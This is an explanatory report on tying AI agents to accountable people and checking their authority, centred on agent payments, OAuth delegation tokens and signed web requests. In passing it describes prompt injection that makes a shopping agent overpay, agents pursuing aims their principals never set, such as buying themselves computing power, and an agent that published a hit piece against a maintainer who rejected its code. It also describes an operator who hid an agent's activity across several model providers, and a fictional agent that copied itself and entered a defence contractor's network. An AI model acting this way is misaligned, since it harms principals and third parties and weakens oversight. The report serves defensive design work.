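# Binding AI agents to accountable people, and monitoring and limiting what the agents do

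## Handing actions to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as paying an invoice, booking a flight, filing a form or sending an email. A chatbot that only writes text can give bad advice, but a person has to act on it before anything happens. An agent acts directly, and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, may find out only afterwards.

People have long handed such errands to employees, brokers and assistants, and the law has settled ways of deciding when an employee's purchase counts as the employer's. These arrangements work less well for AI agents. An agent has no money or legal standing, so nobody can recover a loss from it. It can place orders faster than anyone can read them, and a shop often cannot tell whether the program filling in its checkout form is acting for a customer or a thief. Three security controls address these difficulties: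 tying each agent to a person or organisation that answers for it, capping what it can spend, and monitoring whether it departs from what its principal asked.

### The parties to a purchase

Suppose Ana runs a small design studio and tells an agent to keep the studio stocked with office supplies, spending at most $300 per purchase and $1,000 per month.

Ana is the principal. The agent provider is the company that runs the agent and offers it to her, such as OpenAI for an agent inside ChatGPT. The agent visits the website of a merchant, such as an office supplier, fills a basket and pays by card. A payment network such as Visa or Mastercard passes the merchant's payment request to the bank that issued Ana's card, and the bank approves or declines it within seconds. If Ana later disputes the charge, the network's rules govern the dispute.

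A verifier is a party that checks an agent's authority before acting on its request, and a single order can have several. The merchant may check whether it recognises the agent, the network whether the card details are valid, and the bank whether the charge looks ordinary for Ana. Each sees only part of the transaction. The merchant sees the basket but not Ana's instruction. The bank sees the amount and the merchant's name, but usually not the basket. The agent provider can see the instruction and every step the agent took, but not what is delivered.

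### Authentication, authorisation and the basic tools

Security engineers separate two checks that everyday speech runs together. Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorisation establishes whether that party may do what it is asking to do. When Ana's agent logs in to the supplier's website, the site authenticates it as belonging to Ana's account. Whether the agent may spend $280 on toner is a matter of authorisation, and a successful login does not settle it. (In the card business the word also has a narrower use: the bank's yes to a particular charge.)

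A well-designed agent uses an access token instead of its principal's password. The token is a string of characters that a service issues to a program, and the program sends it with each request. The token can give access to some resources and not others, and it can expire. In the simplest designs, however, anyone who copies the token can use it.

A related tool, the payment token, lets an agent charge a card without seeing its number. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the token as a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The purchase is charged to the real card, but the merchant doesn't see that card's number either.

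A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, but even a small change to the input gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find two inputs with the same hash. If someone changes Ana's instruction from "at most $300" to "at most $3000", its hash will no longer match the original hash.

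Digital signatures build on hashes to show who approved a text. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign an order, Ana's phone computes the order's hash and combines it with her private key to produce the signature. A verifier then runs a calculation on the order, the signature and the public key. It succeeds only if the matching private key was used to sign exactly that order. If the signature fits an order for $280, Ana cannot plausibly say later that she signed for $28. The calculation does not show who was holding the phone or whether that person understood the order.

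### Five ways an order can go wrong

The office supplier receives an order for $280 of printer toner, paid for through Ana's agent, and Ana later complains. The order is under her $300 limit, and nothing about it looks wrong to the supplier. At least five things may have happened.

A thief may have used the agent's stolen credentials to buy the toner, without Ana's agent taking any part in the purchase. Someone who copies the agent's access token can use another machine to order the toner, send it to another address and sell it.

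The agent may instead have placed the order itself, on a stranger's instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an agent reads, such as a product review or an email, and the agent follows that text as though its principal had written it. A line hidden on a web page might direct any shopping agent that reads it to buy one seller's toner at three times the usual price. The credentials are genuine and have not been stolen, so changing Ana's password would not help.

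The agent may have misread the request. Ana asked for toner for "the new printer", and the agent bought cartridges for the old one, which the merchant will not take back. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives a larger example in which an agent books a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It chooses nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counteroffer from which the airline's own agent had dropped the checked bags without saying so. Every payment was authorised, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, argues that payment systems can verify permission to spend but not judgement. Existing dispute procedures also do not clearly establish who should bear such a loss.

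An agent may also understand the request but pursue something its principal did not ask for. It might buy toner when the studio already has plenty, because the seller pays the agent provider a commission and the provider has tuned the agent to favour that seller. OpenAI currently takes no cut of its agents' purchases, but Wagman warns that once a platform earns money from merchants, its agents face a conflict of interest that their users cannot see. Even without a commercial motive, an agent might buy itself extra computing time because that would help it finish its work. Such a purchase might not look unusual, because OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy computing services for themselves within limits that users set, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*.

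The last possibility is that the agent did nothing wrong. Ana wanted the toner, received it, and now tells her bank that the agent bought it without permission. Ortutay and Sweet (2026) report in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* that banks and retailers worry about customers who deny having authorised an agent's purchase. Ana would tell the bank the same story if a thief had copied her token and used it. Only evidence from the purchase itself can distinguish the two cases, and which evidence is useful depends on the type of failure.

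| What happened | Who chose the purchase | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | The thief | The order came from a machine that the agent provider does not run |
| Prompt injection | The attacker, through the agent | The page or message the agent read just before ordering |
| Misreading | The agent, by mistake | Ana's instruction, set beside the order |
| An aim the principal did not ask for | The agent | A pattern across many orders, such as one favoured seller |
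| A dishonest principal | Ana | A record that she approved the purchase |

### Agent payments in 2026

Ana's arrangement is close to what payment companies are now building. On 10 June 2026 Visa announced an agreement with OpenAI to bring Visa's payment network into OpenAI's products. OpenAI supplies the agents and the interface people use to instruct them. Visa provides the network, payment tokens, authorisation, agent identification and fraud monitoring, according to Visa (2026). Visa ties each token to specific agents and uses, which should make a copied token less useful to a thief. Buyers can set spending limits, restrict merchant categories and require approval for some purchases. Axios reports that Visa also handles refunds and chargebacks (card payments reversed after a successful dispute).

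Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, gave an example much like Ana's: a customer asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150, and the chatbot finds a pair and buys it. Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that Visa would still judge disputes by whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He said the rules might change for cases where both did their part properly but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". Prompt injection, misreading and unrequested aims all occur between the customer's request and the merchant's processing. Visa's approach is to try to prevent such problems by changing its token system and collecting more data about each purchase.

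The product that followed was more cautious than the announcement. On 13 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, developed with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI had retired its first attempt at shopping inside ChatGPT, Instant Checkout, in March, after errors and a 4% fee that merchants thought too high. Wallet works through "dots", the personal agents OpenAI introduced in September. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that both hides card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase.

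If Ana used it, she would add a card once. When her agent was ready to pay, she would see the merchant, the items, the total and the chosen card, and approve with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. Her approval would create a record of what she had allowed the agent to buy. The payment network would then issue a payment token that works at the merchant's ordinary checkout. Banks and networks still evaluate the transaction, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, and the merchant remains responsible for delivery and returns. OpenAI cautions that approving a payment does not guarantee that the merchant has accepted the order, so customers should look for the merchant's own confirmation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*.

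At launch, only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible US cards could use Wallet. By 2 December, OpenAI had also opened it to US subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. Users still review and approve every purchase, according to the company statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Global Reach of AI Agents Dots to ChatGPT Subscribers*. For other tasks, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a dot is now less likely to ask for permission its user has already given, though it still checks before important actions.

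So Ana cannot yet give Wallet her standing instruction. OpenAI plans to let users set limits by amount, category and time period and pre-approve purchases within them, but Hindustan Times reports that the first rollout did not include those controls. For now, she has to remember the $300 and $1,000 figures herself each time she approves an order.

Approving every purchase is a strong safeguard while it lasts. A thief who holds the agent's credentials still needs Ana's face or finger. She can spot an unfamiliar merchant or a tripled price before any money moves, and the record of her approval makes it hard for her to deny the purchase later. Approval helps less when the agent misreads her request, since a cartridge for the wrong printer looks much like one for the right printer. It also depends on her attention, which will fade. Forestell expects people to approve most agent purchases at first,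 but asked Ortutay and Sweet to imagine someone doing so a thousand times before the agent offers to stop checking. Wagman thinks the safeguard should be dropped, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button, though this undervalues the searching and comparing the agent does before checkout. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that OpenAI also expects users to hand purchases over entirely in time.

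Many merchants are not ready for that, and some do not want it. United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. Schwab and JPMorgan also block AI agents, according to Constantin, although by December OpenAI listed JPMorgan's consumer bank, Chase, among Wallet's partners. Other sites block agents by accident, because their owners tuned them to stop automated checkout or because their fraud systems flag legitimate agent purchases. A merchant that cannot tell Ana's agent from a thief's script has good reason to refuse both. OpenAI is working with fraud-prevention firms on the false alarms, and it asks merchants to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots.

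Once Ana approves an instruction rather than each order, something else has to replace her check of each order on the screen. Binding identifies who is accountable for an agent's action through a checkable link from the action to the principal who authorised it. A spending limit, which some party enforces outside the agent, caps how much money the agent can spend before someone has to step in. Behavioural monitoring compares the agent's actions over time with its past behaviour, its task and its mandate (the signed record of what its principal allows) to check whether the agent is still doing what its principal asked.

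## What it means to bind an agent to an accountable person

Binding concerns one action at a time. When Ana's agent orders $280 of toner, the order counts as bound to her if four conditions hold:

1. *Instance*: someone checking afterwards can tell which running copy of an agent placed the order.
2. *Link*: a checkable record connects that copy to Ana, and not to another customer of the same agent provider.
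3. *Authority*: Ana gave permission that covers this order.
4. *Recourse*: someone with a legitimate complaint can reach Ana and make her answer, for example by paying, losing her account or appearing in court.

The instance condition is needed because thousands of people may use the same agent product. Their copies run on the same model but have different instructions and have read different things, so one may have picked up a planted command while the rest work normally. Knowing that "ChatGPT" placed an order is therefore of little use. Authority depends on what Ana allowed, and her instruction covers $280 of toner but not $450. Recourse doesn't require the supplier to know her name, as long as somebody can find her when necessary.

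A verifier checks evidence for these conditions, such as a token, a signature or a register entry, because it can't observe them directly. That evidence can look valid even when one of the conditions is false.

### How the idea developed

When an AI system causes harm, an investigator may not know whom to investigate, and a victim may not know whom to ask to shut the system down. To address this, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each instance an ID, much as each aircraft has a tail number. The ID would hold a unique identifier and information such as documentation of the system, a record of earlier incidents and links to any instances that it created or that created it. Others can rely on an ID only if it arrives unaltered, comes from its supposed author and belongs to the instance presenting it. Otherwise an attacker's agent could use the ID of a well-behaved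 one. The paper treated the user's identity as an optional addition that might suit only high-stakes settings, so the proposal dealt mainly with the instance condition.

Two papers gave the human a larger role. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defined "identity binding" as authenticating an identity, then linking it to an agent instance or its actions. It compared this to number plates, which connect a car to a driver through a register. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) added permission to the scheme, so that an outside party such as Ana's supplier should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that this human has allowed the action. To make this possible, the user signs a digital delegation that refers to both the user's identity and the agent's.

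South and colleagues illustrate why a service should be able to detect when a user is an agent. A doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as a doctor and opens every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it ignores the video and bases its diagnosis on the rest. It attaches a standard warning that it has not used all the information, but the doctor overlooks the warning. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have prompted a human to watch the video.

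South and colleagues' scheme doesn't guarantee recourse, however. It allows the link to a person to rely on anything from an email account to a robust digital identity, and anyone can open an email account under a false name.

Most later work calls for more proof. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that a secret key establishes neither who is operating an agent nor whether someone has changed its code, and proposes making the code part of the identity. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) worry about an owner who registers an honest agent, builds up its reputation and then swaps in a malicious model. They propose catching the swap by comparing the agent's behaviour with its declared model. *AI Identity* (2026) goes further and defines identity as a continuing match between what an agent is declared to be and what it is observed to do. That definition makes behavioural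 monitoring part of binding. Keeping the two separate is more useful, because a merchant can check a signed link in the seconds before a sale but can't review an agent's past conduct in that time.

Other authors have focused on agents that pass work to other agents. Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar (2026), in *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority*, want every action to be traceable to the human who started the task, however many agents handled it. A survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority passed on. The four conditions include both, since Ana should not have to answer for an order just because her agent placed it.

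### Logging in, having a name and being human

If Ana gives her agent the password to her account with the supplier, the supplier's records will show that Ana logged in, but not whether she, her agent or a thief placed the order. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes this as agents impersonating their users. It argues that agents should instead show that they act on a user's behalf while remaining distinguishable from that user. A login also doesn't show what Ana allowed the agent to buy. Whether the login provides recourse depends on how carefully the service checked her identity when she signed up. A bank will have checked it carefully, but a discussion forum probably won't have.

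*AICID* (2026) proposes permanent identifiers for AI systems that write scientific papers, modelled on ORCID, the identifier many human researchers use. A human operator would have to log in with their own ORCID to register an AI author, so readers could find out who runs it. The register would not show whether the operator approved a particular paper. Identifiers are also easy to copy, and Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out that ORCID offers no reliable way to check that someone quoting an ORCID is the researcher it belongs to.

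An agent can also have a public name but no known owner. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, which had its own account on the code-sharing site GitHub, submitted code to the Matplotlib software project. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's maintainers, rejected it. The agent then searched through his past contributions and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that nobody had claimed responsibility and that the agent was still running.

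The operator eventually came forward, but anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he had switched the agent between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. He said he had neither ordered the article nor read it before publication, and that he usually gave the agent guidance like "Respond how you want." He left it running for six days after the article appeared. Shambaugh could ask him to shut it down but had no way to make him. Both the link to an identifiable person and recourse were missing, and it is hard to say whether such loose instructions gave the agent authority to write the article.

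Proof of personhood shows that a real and unique human is behind an account without naming that person. It can stop one person from posing as many, but it does not identify the agent that acted or show that the person approved an order.

### Five hard cases

*A shared service account.* A service account is a login that belongs to software instead of a person. Suppose Ana's studio has separate agents for supplies, travel and invoices that all use one service account, and a supplier receives a duplicate order for toner. The supplier can trace the order to the studio, which can pay, so the link and recourse hold at the level of the business. The instance condition fails because Ana can't tell which agent placed the order. She may have to stop all three, and she can't check whether the one responsible had permission to buy toner. When several people share one agent, the link is weakened instead.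 South notes that no popular protocol supports an agent in a group chat whose members have different permissions.

A thief who knows Ana's passcode uses her stolen phone to approve an order. The supplier can identify the agent, connect it to Ana and find her, but the agent lacked authority because she never gave permission. All the evidence suggests that she did, because the approval came from her phone and was signed with her key. Requiring her face or fingerprint makes this harder, but it can't protect her from someone who forces her to approve an order.

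Omar handled purchasing for the studio and set up the supplies agent through his work login. He leaves on Friday, and on Monday the agent orders more paper. If the agent's authority came from Omar's own permission to buy for the studio, it ended when he left. If Ana had approved the standing instruction on behalf of the studio, the instruction would survive his departure, just as a contract he had signed for her would. Even then, the link would need to be updated, because the agent is still linked to Omar, who no longer controls it. Even if the agent's authority has ended, the supplier may be able to hold the studio to the order if it reasonably believed the agent still had authority.

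Lee, who has no money, accepts $50 from a stranger to register a shopping agent in Lee's name. The agent then runs up $5,000 in unpaid bills. Recourse fails for anyone who wants to be paid, because Lee can't pay. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists similar cases in which the responsible human is dead, abroad, hard to find or without assets that a court could take. In Lee's case the link is also false, because the record names Lee but the stranger gives the instructions. Chan, Kolt and colleagues expect some people to refuse to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin the ID's reputation. They also compare the problem to adults buying alcohol for minors, which is difficult to prevent.

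*A unique but unnamed human.* FAI's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes tying every agent to a real and unique person without disclosing anything else about that person. Each service would know the person only by a pseudonym. After an unpaid order, a supplier could ban the pseudonym but would have no one to bill or sue. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the real name and release it when needed, much as internet providers can disclose customer information in a criminal investigation. The supplier would then have recourse without learning the name in the ordinary course of business. An agent can therefore be bound to a person who is anonymous to merchants, as long as someone can identify that person.

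### Does binding make agents safer?

The argument for treating binding as a security control, and not just as record-keeping, has three premises. People who can be identified are less likely to misuse agents. Merchants and banks can refuse agents that nobody answers for. When something goes wrong, investigators can find the person responsible.

The first premise is plausible for deliberate fraud. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite a US case in which one person generated music by computer and streamed it through many fake accounts, defrauding Spotify of millions of dollars. The scheme would have been much harder to run if each account had been traceable to the same person. But deterrence works on people deciding whether to do something wrong. When a hidden line on a web page makes Ana's agent overpay for toner, Ana hasn't decided anything, and the agent isn't bound to the person who planted the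 line. Nor does anyone choose the outcome when an agent buys cartridges for the wrong printer.

Accountability can also make people careful. If Ana knows that she will have to answer for her agent, she has reason to pick a reliable one and give it clear instructions. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs a tie between an AI's actions and a human principal, which they call "thin identity", so that people take reasonable precautions. But they doubt that it is enough, because principals often can't predict what an agent will decide, and watching every decision would defeat the purpose of delegating. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that when an agent departs from its instructions, it may commit a crime for which neither its user nor its developer is responsible.

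Arbel and colleagues would add "thick identity", which sorts AI agents into lasting units with consistent goals so that the law can penalise the agents themselves. They propose companies that humans own and AIs run, reasoning that the AIs would obey the law to avoid losing the company's money and computing power. This remedy is speculative because it relies on competition to eliminate companies whose AIs have conflicting goals. Their explanation of why human accountability falls short doesn't depend on this remedy.

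They also point out that anyone who might be liable for an agent, even an honest user, has a reason to make it hard to trace. MJ Rathbun's operator spread his agent's activity across several companies and withheld his name even when he apologised. Accountability will mostly deter people who have accepted it, unless there is some disadvantage to leaving an agent unbound.

Naming an accountable person can itself cause harm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in automated systems and found that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even when that person had little control. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses it for cases where the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology.

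Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident. Yet within a fortnight the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish argues that this account left out the people who had designed the controls and neglected the maintenance, though she doesn't deny that the operators made serious mistakes.

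There is some evidence that people judge AI-assisted work in the same way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants. Each participant read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake in handling loans, without being told which member was at fault. One member was always human, and the other was an AI in some versions and a human in others. Participants rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the partner was an AI, even when they imagined themselves as the human in the team. They seem to have seen the AI as less autonomous, and therefore the human as the one who could have acted differently. The experiments used imagined workplace teams, not customers and their shopping agents, and did not directly test how a court or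 a bank would apportion blame. But they give a reason to expect that a person whose name is attached to an agent's mistake will receive more than a fair share of the blame.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against adding people to a chain of agents merely to absorb liability. An inquiry should start with the person the agent is bound to, and may then extend to a manager, an employer or the agent provider.

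The second premise is that verifiers can turn unbound agents away, which would give people a reason to accept accountability. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that services could ask for IDs where agents make large payments or contact people, and could slow down agents that have none. Web browsers did something similar when they began warning users about sites without secure connections, which put pressure on site owners to upgrade. The researchers did not recommend banning agents without IDs, and proposed limited trials in which those agents could still use services.

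Refusal only works if the verifier can recognise an agent. An agent that operates an ordinary web browser can pass itself off as a human customer, and the puzzles that websites use to detect bots have become unreliable. Strict refusal would also shut out some legitimate users, such as people who run an agent on a home computer without an agent provider and may have no easy way to obtain an ID. And proof that someone answers for an agent doesn't show that the agent is safe. Website certification had a similar problem. A company called TRUSTe certified privacy policies but often failed to check them, and Chan, Wei and colleagues cite research which found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. Refusal is likely to be most effective where the agent needs something it can't get elsewhere, such as a bank's approval of a payment.

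Chan, Kolt and colleagues illustrate tracing with a person who tells an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent creates several more agents, possibly with different providers, and each makes calls under its own ID. When victims complain, the telephone company matches the calls to the IDs. Police take the IDs to the providers, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links from each calling agent to the original agent and its user. Chan, Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that police might reach the same person through internet addresses, so IDs might only save them time. The scammer could also choose providers that don't issue IDs, unless the telephone company requires them.

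A forged or stolen ID could send the police to an innocent person who lacks the money or expertise to prove the system wrong, so Chan, Kolt and colleagues advise against treating an ID as the only evidence. Even a genuine ID does not show what a person intended. In a fictional case from Arbel and colleagues, a family accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up its internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other AI systems. Three months later, FBI agents arrive to ask why the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The records mention an agent that nobody admits to running. Good binding would reveal who sent that agent, but not whether the person wanted to break into the network, gave a careless instruction or was tricked by someone else.

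Binding deals well with two of the five ways Ana's toner order could go wrong. A check of the instance can expose stolen credentials before the supplier ships anything, and the record of Ana's authority contradicts a false denial. The other three are a prompt injection, a misreading and a purchase that serves an aim she never asked for. In these cases the studio gets the wrong toner even though all four conditions hold, because the order still comes from her agent, costs less than $300 and can be traced to a customer who can pay.

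Binding the agent to Ana doesn't track how much of her money it has spent either. Three orders of $280 fit within her monthly limit of $1,000. A fourth would bring the total to $1,120, so the agent isn't authorized to place it. But if the agent placed each order with a different supplier, the fourth supplier would see only one $280 order from an agent properly linked to Ana, and would have no reason to refuse it.

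## How the tie between person and agent is proved

Each of the four suppliers accepted that the agent was acting for Ana. How much they could rely on this depends on the evidence, which might be anything from her password to a code computed from her face. The techniques below differ in what a verifier learns and what a thief has to steal, and are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

### Using the person's own login

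The simplest way for an agent to act for Ana is to log in as her, which is a form of impersonation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines an impersonator as a party that has someone else's rights in a given setting and is indistinguishable from that person there. The supplier learns only that whoever logged in knew Ana's password.

A thief with the password can do anything Ana can do on the site, which may include changing the delivery address and then the password. Giving the password to an agent also creates a new way to steal it. If the language model can read the password, an attacker may be able to plant an instruction that gets the model to paste it into an email or a web form. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Okta and other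 companies, therefore forbids the model any access to credentials. The software around the model has to hold them and attach them to requests. The draft also advises against static API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs, because anyone who copies one can use it.

An agent can impersonate Ana without her password if a service issues it a token that identifies only her. The token can be limited to placing orders and expire after an hour. A thief could do less with it than with her password, but the supplier would still think it was dealing with Ana in person.

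### Tokens that identify both parties

OAuth is a widely used framework that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. The agent sends Ana's browser to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens for the supplier's site. She logs in, sees what access the agent is requesting and approves it. The server returns a short-lived code, which the agent exchanges for an access token. During the exchange, the agent authenticates with its own credential so the server can identify which program is collecting the token.

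An "on behalf of" token identifies the agent as well as the person. Jones and colleagues' standard defines a field for this called `act`, short for actor. A token for Ana's agent might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "supplier-login",
  "aud": "supplier-orders",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "supplies-agent-01" },
  "scope": "create_order",
  "nbf": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796463000
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the server that issued the token, and `aud` identifies the service that should accept it. The `sub` (subject) field identifies Ana, whose rights the agent is using, and `act` identifies the agent. The scope allows the agent to create orders. The token is valid for 30 minutes, and the last two numbers give the start and end of that period in seconds since the beginning of 1970. The server normally signs the token, so nobody can change a field without invalidating the signature.

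The supplier now learns that an authorization server has connected this agent to Ana and allows it to place orders. That is evidence for the instance, link and authority conditions, as long as `supplies-agent-01` refers to one running copy, not a whole product. The evidence of authority is coarse, because `create_order` covers televisions as well as toner. The token adds no evidence about recourse.

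An agent can also obtain such a token by submitting two others, one for Ana and one for itself. Ana's token can contain a `may_act` field listing who may act for her, and the server can check the agent against it. If the agent submits only Ana's token, the server can't issue a delegation token, and the agent is impersonating Ana again.

Engineers have not settled where a token should identify the agent. Kasselman and colleagues put it in `client_id`, a field for the program that requested the token. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards offer no consistent way to represent the actor, forcing companies to rely on their own conventions. The inconsistency could matter in a dispute because a supplier that looks only for `act` might miss an agent listed under `client_id` and record the order as Ana's own. Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth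 2.0 Extension*, proposed identifying the specific agent in the request for Ana's consent, but their draft expired in February 2026. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues.

None of this helps if the agent skips the authorization server. An agent might ask "Shall I order the toner?" in its chat window and treat Ana's click as permission, but Kasselman and colleagues say that such a click is not authorization by itself. The agent should have the server confirm Ana's approval, for example through a notification on her phone. Otherwise the supplier has to rely on the agent's claim that she clicked.

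An ordinary access token of this kind is called a bearer token. A thief who finds Ana's token in a log file can use it to order from this supplier until it expires, but not to access her bank account or change her password. The supplier's records will wrongly show that Ana's agent placed the orders. If the authorization server doesn't check who is asking, the thief may also be able to exchange the token for new ones. Jones and colleagues' standard doesn't guarantee that cancelling the first token will cancel the others.

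### Tokens that need a private key

The issuer can tie a token to a key so that a copy of the token is useless on its own. The agent keeps a private key, and the issuer puts the matching public key, or a hash of it, into the token. With each request, the agent signs a short message containing details such as the destination, the time and a unique number. The supplier checks this signature against the key in the token. The agent never sends the private key, so someone who finds the token in a log can't use it.

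When the connection opens, the agent can also prove that it has the key. Web connections use an encryption protocol called TLS, in which normally only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the agent presents one too. This stops working when a shop puts a security or traffic-management service in front of its website, because that service ends the agent's connection and opens a new one to the shop. A signature inside the request passes through such services unchanged, but someone who copies the entire signed request can send it again. Verifiers limit such replays by accepting only recent requests that are addressed to them and carry a unique number they have not seen before.

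To sign with a private key, a thief has to copy it or take over the machine that uses it. Some computers keep keys in a chip that never releases them. This prevents copying, but an intruder who controls the machine can still use the chip to sign.

If a product page uses prompt injection to make Ana's agent order overpriced toner, the agent's own software still signs the order with the correct key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority.

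### Signed web requests and Visa's protocol

OAuth works when the supplier relies on an authorization server where Ana can log in. A shop her agent is visiting for the first time may have no such arrangement. Web Bot Auth, which OpenAI asks merchants to recognise, is meant for this situation. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an IETF draft, describes how it works. The agent provider publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent includes that address in each request and signs the request. The shop then fetches the keys and checks the signature.

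The shop learns that the signer holds a key published at that address. Meunier and Major acknowledge that this doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request, and that their protocol doesn't authenticate people or define delegation. A provider whose address gets a bad reputation can start again at another. The protocol is for honest providers that want shops to recognise them.

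A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* gives a sample request from a shopping agent. The signature covers the name of the website and the path of the page, is valid for one hour and includes a nonce, a random value for one-time use. If the shop doesn't keep track of nonces, it will accept copies of the request for the rest of the hour. That does little harm when the agent is only looking at a catalogue. For an order, the signature should also cover the contents, or someone who obtained the request could change the quantity without invalidating the signature. One signing method that Kasselman and colleagues recommend covers the contents by including a hash of them.

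Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same kind of signature. The merchant reconstructs the signed text from the request and checks it with the agent's public key, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. The agent indicates whether it is browsing or buying, sends data to help the merchant recognise an existing customer, and may add payment details. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that merchants check the signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents. A merchant therefore learns that Visa has approved the agent, which Web Bot Auth alone would not show.

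The evidence about Ana is weaker. The signed parts of Cloudflare's sample request don't identify a cardholder, although Cloudflare says the request verifies that the agent may browse for a specific Visa cardholder. The customer data comes separately. According to the Legal Context Protocol, a project independent of Visa, the agent signs the customer and payment data with the same private key as the request. So the merchant has a statement by a Visa-approved agent that it is acting for Ana, but nothing signed by Ana. Someone who stole that key could make the same statement about any customer whose details they had, though they would still need a working payment token to buy anything. Proof that Ana approved a purchase has to come from elsewhere, such as the face or fingerprint check in ChatGPT Wallet.

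### Credentials for owners and for humans

Ana can sign the link between herself and her agent using a verifiable credential, a signed digital statement that its holder stores and shows to others. Suppose her bank signs a credential stating that a certain public key belongs to her. She uses the matching private key to sign a second credential, which identifies the agent by its own public key and states that it may act for her until 31 December. The agent shows both credentials to the supplier and signs the order with its own private key. The supplier can follow the signatures from the order to the agent, then to Ana, then to the bank.

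A thief who steals the agent's key can pose as that agent until the credential expires or Ana withdraws it, but would need Ana's key to appoint other agents. With her key, the thief could appoint any number of them.

Ramil and colleagues propose building ownership credentials on decentralised identifiers, which anyone can create from a pair of keys without registering with an authority. They argue that a central registrar suits agents poorly because agents can be copied and retired at machine speed on many platforms. But a decentralised identifier doesn't by itself show who created it, and their own threat model assumes that attackers can register valid ones at negligible cost. For the human owner, their scheme relies on whatever identifier the person already has, which may also be a decentralised one. If Ana created hers herself, the supplier could be certain that the agent belonged to the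 holder of a particular key and still not know whom to bill. Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier scheme for depending on trusted issuers to vouch for agents, but it is hard to see an alternative to such issuers for the human owner, because someone has to have checked who Ana is.

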